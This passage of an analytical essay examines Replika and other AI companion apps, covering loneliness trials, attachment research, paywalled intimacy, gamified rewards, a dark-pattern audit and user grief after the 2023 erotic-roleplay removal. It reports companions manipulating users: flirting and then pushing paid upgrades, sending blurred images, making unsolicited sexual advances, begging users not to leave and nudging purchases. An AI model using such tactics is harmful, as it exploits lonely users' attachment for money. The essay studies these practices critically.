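Defenders of companion apps can also cite controlled evidence, some of it on Replika. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned some of 120 severely lonely college students to use Replika regularly. Those students became less lonely. They followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings and getting help with academic work. The trial therefore shows that Replika can help people who use it in a structured way, but it is weaker evidence about people who chat with it alone every night.

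In De Freitas's earlier experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This is compatible with his team's later findings on goodbyes, since a companion can make someone feel better and still make it awkward to leave.

Surveys of Replika's users also report benefits. Hadero (2024) describes a Stanford survey of about 1,000 students who used the app. Three percent, or around 30 students, said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. About three times as many students said that the app stimulated their human relationships as said that it displaced them. If Replika did help even a few of the 30, that is a large benefit to weigh against the harms. But the survey had no comparison group, and it reached people who had kept using the app for at least a month, so those who found it useless or upsetting had probably already left.

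Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial in which investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from relationships with people, though only for some groups.

Whether users become dependent is less settled than either side tends to suggest. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that the 12 studies it covered do not establish true attachment or addiction. People use both words loosely. Someone who talks to Replika every day and would miss it has a habit they value, but addiction normally means that a person has lost control over a habit and keeps it up despite harm. Interviews with people who like their companions are a poor way to detect that.

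Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have partly filled this gap with randomised trials of more than 3,500 people. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", and tracked how people responded, including whether they felt distress at separation. Relationship-seeking models produced more attachment. A month of regular use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health, which fits poorly with the shorter studies on loneliness.

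Kirk's team tested its own versions of a model rather than Replika, and its study lasted a month, while some Replika users spend years with one companion. The results are still relevant to the love-bombing charge, because attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking models and weaker with the most intense ones. If Replika's users respond similarly, they would become less attached to a companion that declares its love in the first week than to one that is simply warm.

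## Paid intimacy, levels and rewards in the app

Affection from a Replika companion can also lead to a sale. Critics object most to paywalled intimacy, meaning romantic or sexual features, or closeness itself, available only to paying users.

### From free chat to the subscription screen

A new user starts with free chat and a friendly companion. Many conversations eventually turn romantic, because either the user or the companion starts to flirt. A subscription screen then appears when the user reaches something Luka charges for, such as a picture or romantic partner status.

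According to TweakTown, companions in the early version of the app would start flirting with users and then tell them that going further would cost US$70, roughly the price of a year's subscription at the time.

Chow reports a similar allegation in the complaint to the FTC. The filers say that a companion sends a blurred "romantic" image, and that a user who taps on it gets a pop-up ad for the premium version. They also allege that companions send messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

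Luka's own help pages support the allegation about images. They list "unblurred messages and photos", including romantic selfies, as a benefit of Replika's Pro subscription, which implies that other users get blurred ones. It's less clear whether Luka still blurs pictures under its newer plans, since the December 2026 price listing in *Replika AI Companion* doesn't mention blurring. Pro also unlocks roleplay during voice calls.

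The allegation about timing is harder to assess because, if Luka charges for romance, upgrade prompts will appear when conversations turn romantic, even if nobody planned to target users when they were vulnerable. Critics would have a stronger case if companions brought up romance with users who hadn't asked for it, or if prompts also followed emotional moments unrelated to romance, such as a user talking about a death.

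There is some evidence that companions raised sex uninvited. Researchers at Drexel University found 800 reports of unsolicited sexual advances in 35,105 negative Google Play reviews of Replika, according to The Day After AI's *Replika AI Chatbot Faces Scrutiny Over Alleged Inappropriate Behaviour*. That is about 2 percent of the negative reviews, and it doesn't show how common the advances were among all users. But 800 reports are too many to be explained by a few strange conversations. The claim about prompts at other emotional moments rests mostly on the complaint.

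When an App Store reviewer asked Luka to make roleplay free for everyone, the company replied that it had moved romantic options to the paid Pro tier because they are "part of a change in relationship 'status'". This explains how Luka organises the product, but not why it charges for a change of status.

### Levels, coins and the companion's mood

Replika also borrows from video games. Users earn experience points (XP) by chatting, and enough points take them to a higher level, which unlocks rewards. In *What is XP and how does it work?*, Replika tells users that there are no daily limits and that the companion will know them "noticeably better" by Level 30. It adds, "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!"

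Australia's regulator, eSafety, says that the companion's mood also depends on how many gifts or coins the user gives it. Many games reward people for playing, but Replika ties the reward to a character that many users care about. A user who stops using the app for a week may feel that they have made someone unhappy. The software has no mood, so the feature can motivate only people who respond as if it had one.

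Users earn coins each time they reach a new level and each day they open the app. On the seventh day they get what Replika calls a "special secret gift", and then the cycle starts again. Users mostly buy a second currency, gems, with real money, according to the Welsh government's education site Hwb. Both currencies buy personality traits for the companion, such as "Sassy". Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work?* states that users can't earn traits through chatting, although chatting raises their level, which earns them coins they can spend on traits.

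The daily reward gives people a reason to open the app when they have nothing to say. Nobody outside Luka has measured how well the reward works. Free users probably benefit less from the levels than they used to because of the message cap.

### The Trinity College Dublin audit

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside study of these features. The team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, started with more than 130 apps, chose five popular ones that simulate relationships and let users customise the character, and tested them in November 2025.

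Acting as a user, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The script had three rounds: signing up, exploring the free features, and paying. In the last round, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the features they unlocked, and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send.

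The whole team annotated the recordings from the first round. In the other two rounds, two people annotated each app independently and then met to compare notes. They looked for two main kinds of dark pattern. Information flow covers false, missing, unclear or late information, such as a feature that looks free until the user taps it. Choice architecture covers how an app presents options, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Annotators used a third, open-ended category for anything else that seemed manipulative.

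| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 |

Replika had the most dark patterns in both main categories. It had a clear lead in information flow, where annotators most often found that the app left out something users needed to know. In choice architecture, it had only two more than Nomi. Its overall lead over Linky was also small after including the open-ended category.

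The counts don't measure how bad each pattern is. Linky has slot-machine games and sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, so few people would consider it gentler than Replika. Annotators can also find more patterns in an app with more screens. Replika has a long sign-up survey, a shop and a diary, while Nomi has no shop or levels. The audit is stronger evidence that Replika contains dark patterns than that it is the worst of the five apps.

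Of Replika's 51 instances of anthropomorphic design, 23 implied that the companion had inner states such as emotions or desires. Paradot had more instances overall, but Replika had the most of this type.

Annotators recorded no erotic or objectifying content in Replika, compared with 24 instances in Linky. This is some evidence against the idea that Replika lures new users with sexual content. But the researcher kept to default settings wherever possible, so the result is weak evidence of what someone who wants a romantic companion would see.

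Rauh and colleagues also describe how some of the features connect attachment to spending:

- Levels track the user's "relationship" with the companion, and in Replika, Linky and Paradot, higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".
- Some entries in the companion's diary seem to encourage users to disclose more about themselves.
- The companion's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen, and it reacts happily when the user buys something for it.

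Showing the avatar with the subscription prices is probably the clearest example of Luka using the relationship to sell. Luka could easily show the prices on a blank screen, but users have to decline in front of a character they may think of as a friend.

The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika's expressed concern and asked "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Nomi's begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The Harvard study of goodbyes might have counted Replika's reply as pressure to respond, though it's mild, and plenty of companies ask departing customers why they are leaving. Rauh and colleagues also point out that it is a single message. More importantly in practice, they found that Replika, like three of the other apps, didn't explain clearly how to unsubscribe.

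The audit has other limits. One person used each app, as a man who wanted to talk to a female character. The use was brief, so the audit can't show what happens over months. The counts also depend on judgement, and annotators disagreed about 12 percent of the items in the open-ended category, often over whether a common sales technique was bad enough to include. The researchers didn't measure effects on users, so we don't know whether the avatar on the subscription screen increases subscriptions.

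### The removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic roleplay, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had gone along with sexual conversations now answered "let's change the subject". The removal unintentionally showed how attached people had become to a feature Luka sold.

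Luka said it had never intended the app for erotic roleplay, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Users pointed to advertisements that had promised sexual relationships. Luka's claim is hard to reconcile with those advertisements, or with people having paid for the feature.

Users reacted so strongly that moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version of their companion.

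De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the removal as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotions in each post. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later, less controversial update.

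Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, which suggests that many people were reacting as customers as well as partners. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether.

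De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The respondents were probably not typical of Replika users or of people in general, because they came from Replika's own online communities and those in the first survey felt about as close to apps and brands as to their colleagues.

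Forum posts can't show what would have happened without the update, so the team also ran an experiment in which 320 users of various AI companions imagined an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 for mourning, against 8 for those who imagined no change. The score was 39 when they could restore the old companion. These are guesses about an imaginary loss, but they suggest that what Luka did in March 2023 helped.

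A later version of the research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. It covers 54,861 posts and adds a second case from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. About 20 percent of the Replika posts about losing the chatbot also mentioned mental health, as did about 15 percent of the ChatGPT posts about losing it.

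The size of the increase in negative posts after Replika's update is somewhat uncertain. The later version gives a share of 13 percent before the update, but the daily averages in the earlier version imply around 25 percent. Both versions give about 38 percent afterwards. A different classifier or time window could explain the different starting figures.

### Why grief is weak evidence of manipulation

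The distress shows that people were attached to their companions, but not how they became attached or whether the attachment was bad for them. People also grieve for pets without having been manipulated into the attachment or harmed by it.

OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant and doesn't give it levels or a diary, yet some of its users also wrote that their chatbot was "gone". Regular conversation with a warm chatbot may therefore be enough to cause grief. Replika's users may have reacted more strongly because of the app's design, because of the kind of people who choose a companion app, or because they lost a sexual relationship and not just a friendly tone. De Freitas told Boles he suspects a mixture of design and individual differences. He also said attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

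The removal also suggests that Luka doesn't always put revenue first, since it switched off a feature people were paying for and faced hundreds of posts about refunds. But it showed how much power the company has over attached users, because Luka changed their companions overnight, without warning, and then decided who could have the old ones back.

### When charging for closeness becomes exploitative

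Luka has a reasonable defense. Running a chatbot costs money, and most apps with a free version charge for the features people want most. Dating apps blur the faces of people who have liked a free user, and language-learning apps reward daily use. If these practices are acceptable in those apps, critics need to explain why they are wrong in Replika.

Many users also want romance. De Freitas and colleagues estimate that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion before the removal. In The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*, a 66-year-old man who calls his Replika his wife says he "cannot live a happy life without" it. He is getting something he values, even if some people find that sad, and it would be presumptuous to say that Luka tricked him into wanting it.

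Unlike most apps, Replika can sell through a character the user loves. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, defines these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they serve the product's interests instead of their own. By this definition, charging for romance isn't exploitative in itself, but it becomes so if the companion creates a need and Luka then charges to satisfy it. One interviewee, who used an unnamed AI companion, said that arguments with it used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay". A Replika companion would be doing much the same if it made sexual advances to a user who wanted a friend and then sent a blurred picture, or if it seemed hurt when the user didn't buy it anything. Some companions described in Zhang and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts nudged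 users to make purchases, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

Deception would also be unacceptable. The FTC took action against the operator of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, for sending users messages from fake people and falsely promising that subscribers could find out who had sent them. Replika's users, by contrast, know the sender is a chatbot. Replika would be much more like Sendit if people paid to unblur a picture and got something other than what the blurred version had led them to expect.

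Subscribers' willingness to keep paying may not show that they enjoy Replika. In the month-long trials of relationship-seeking models, people enjoyed the chatbots less over time but became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If the same happens with Replika, some people will renew their subscriptions even though they no longer enjoy the app much.
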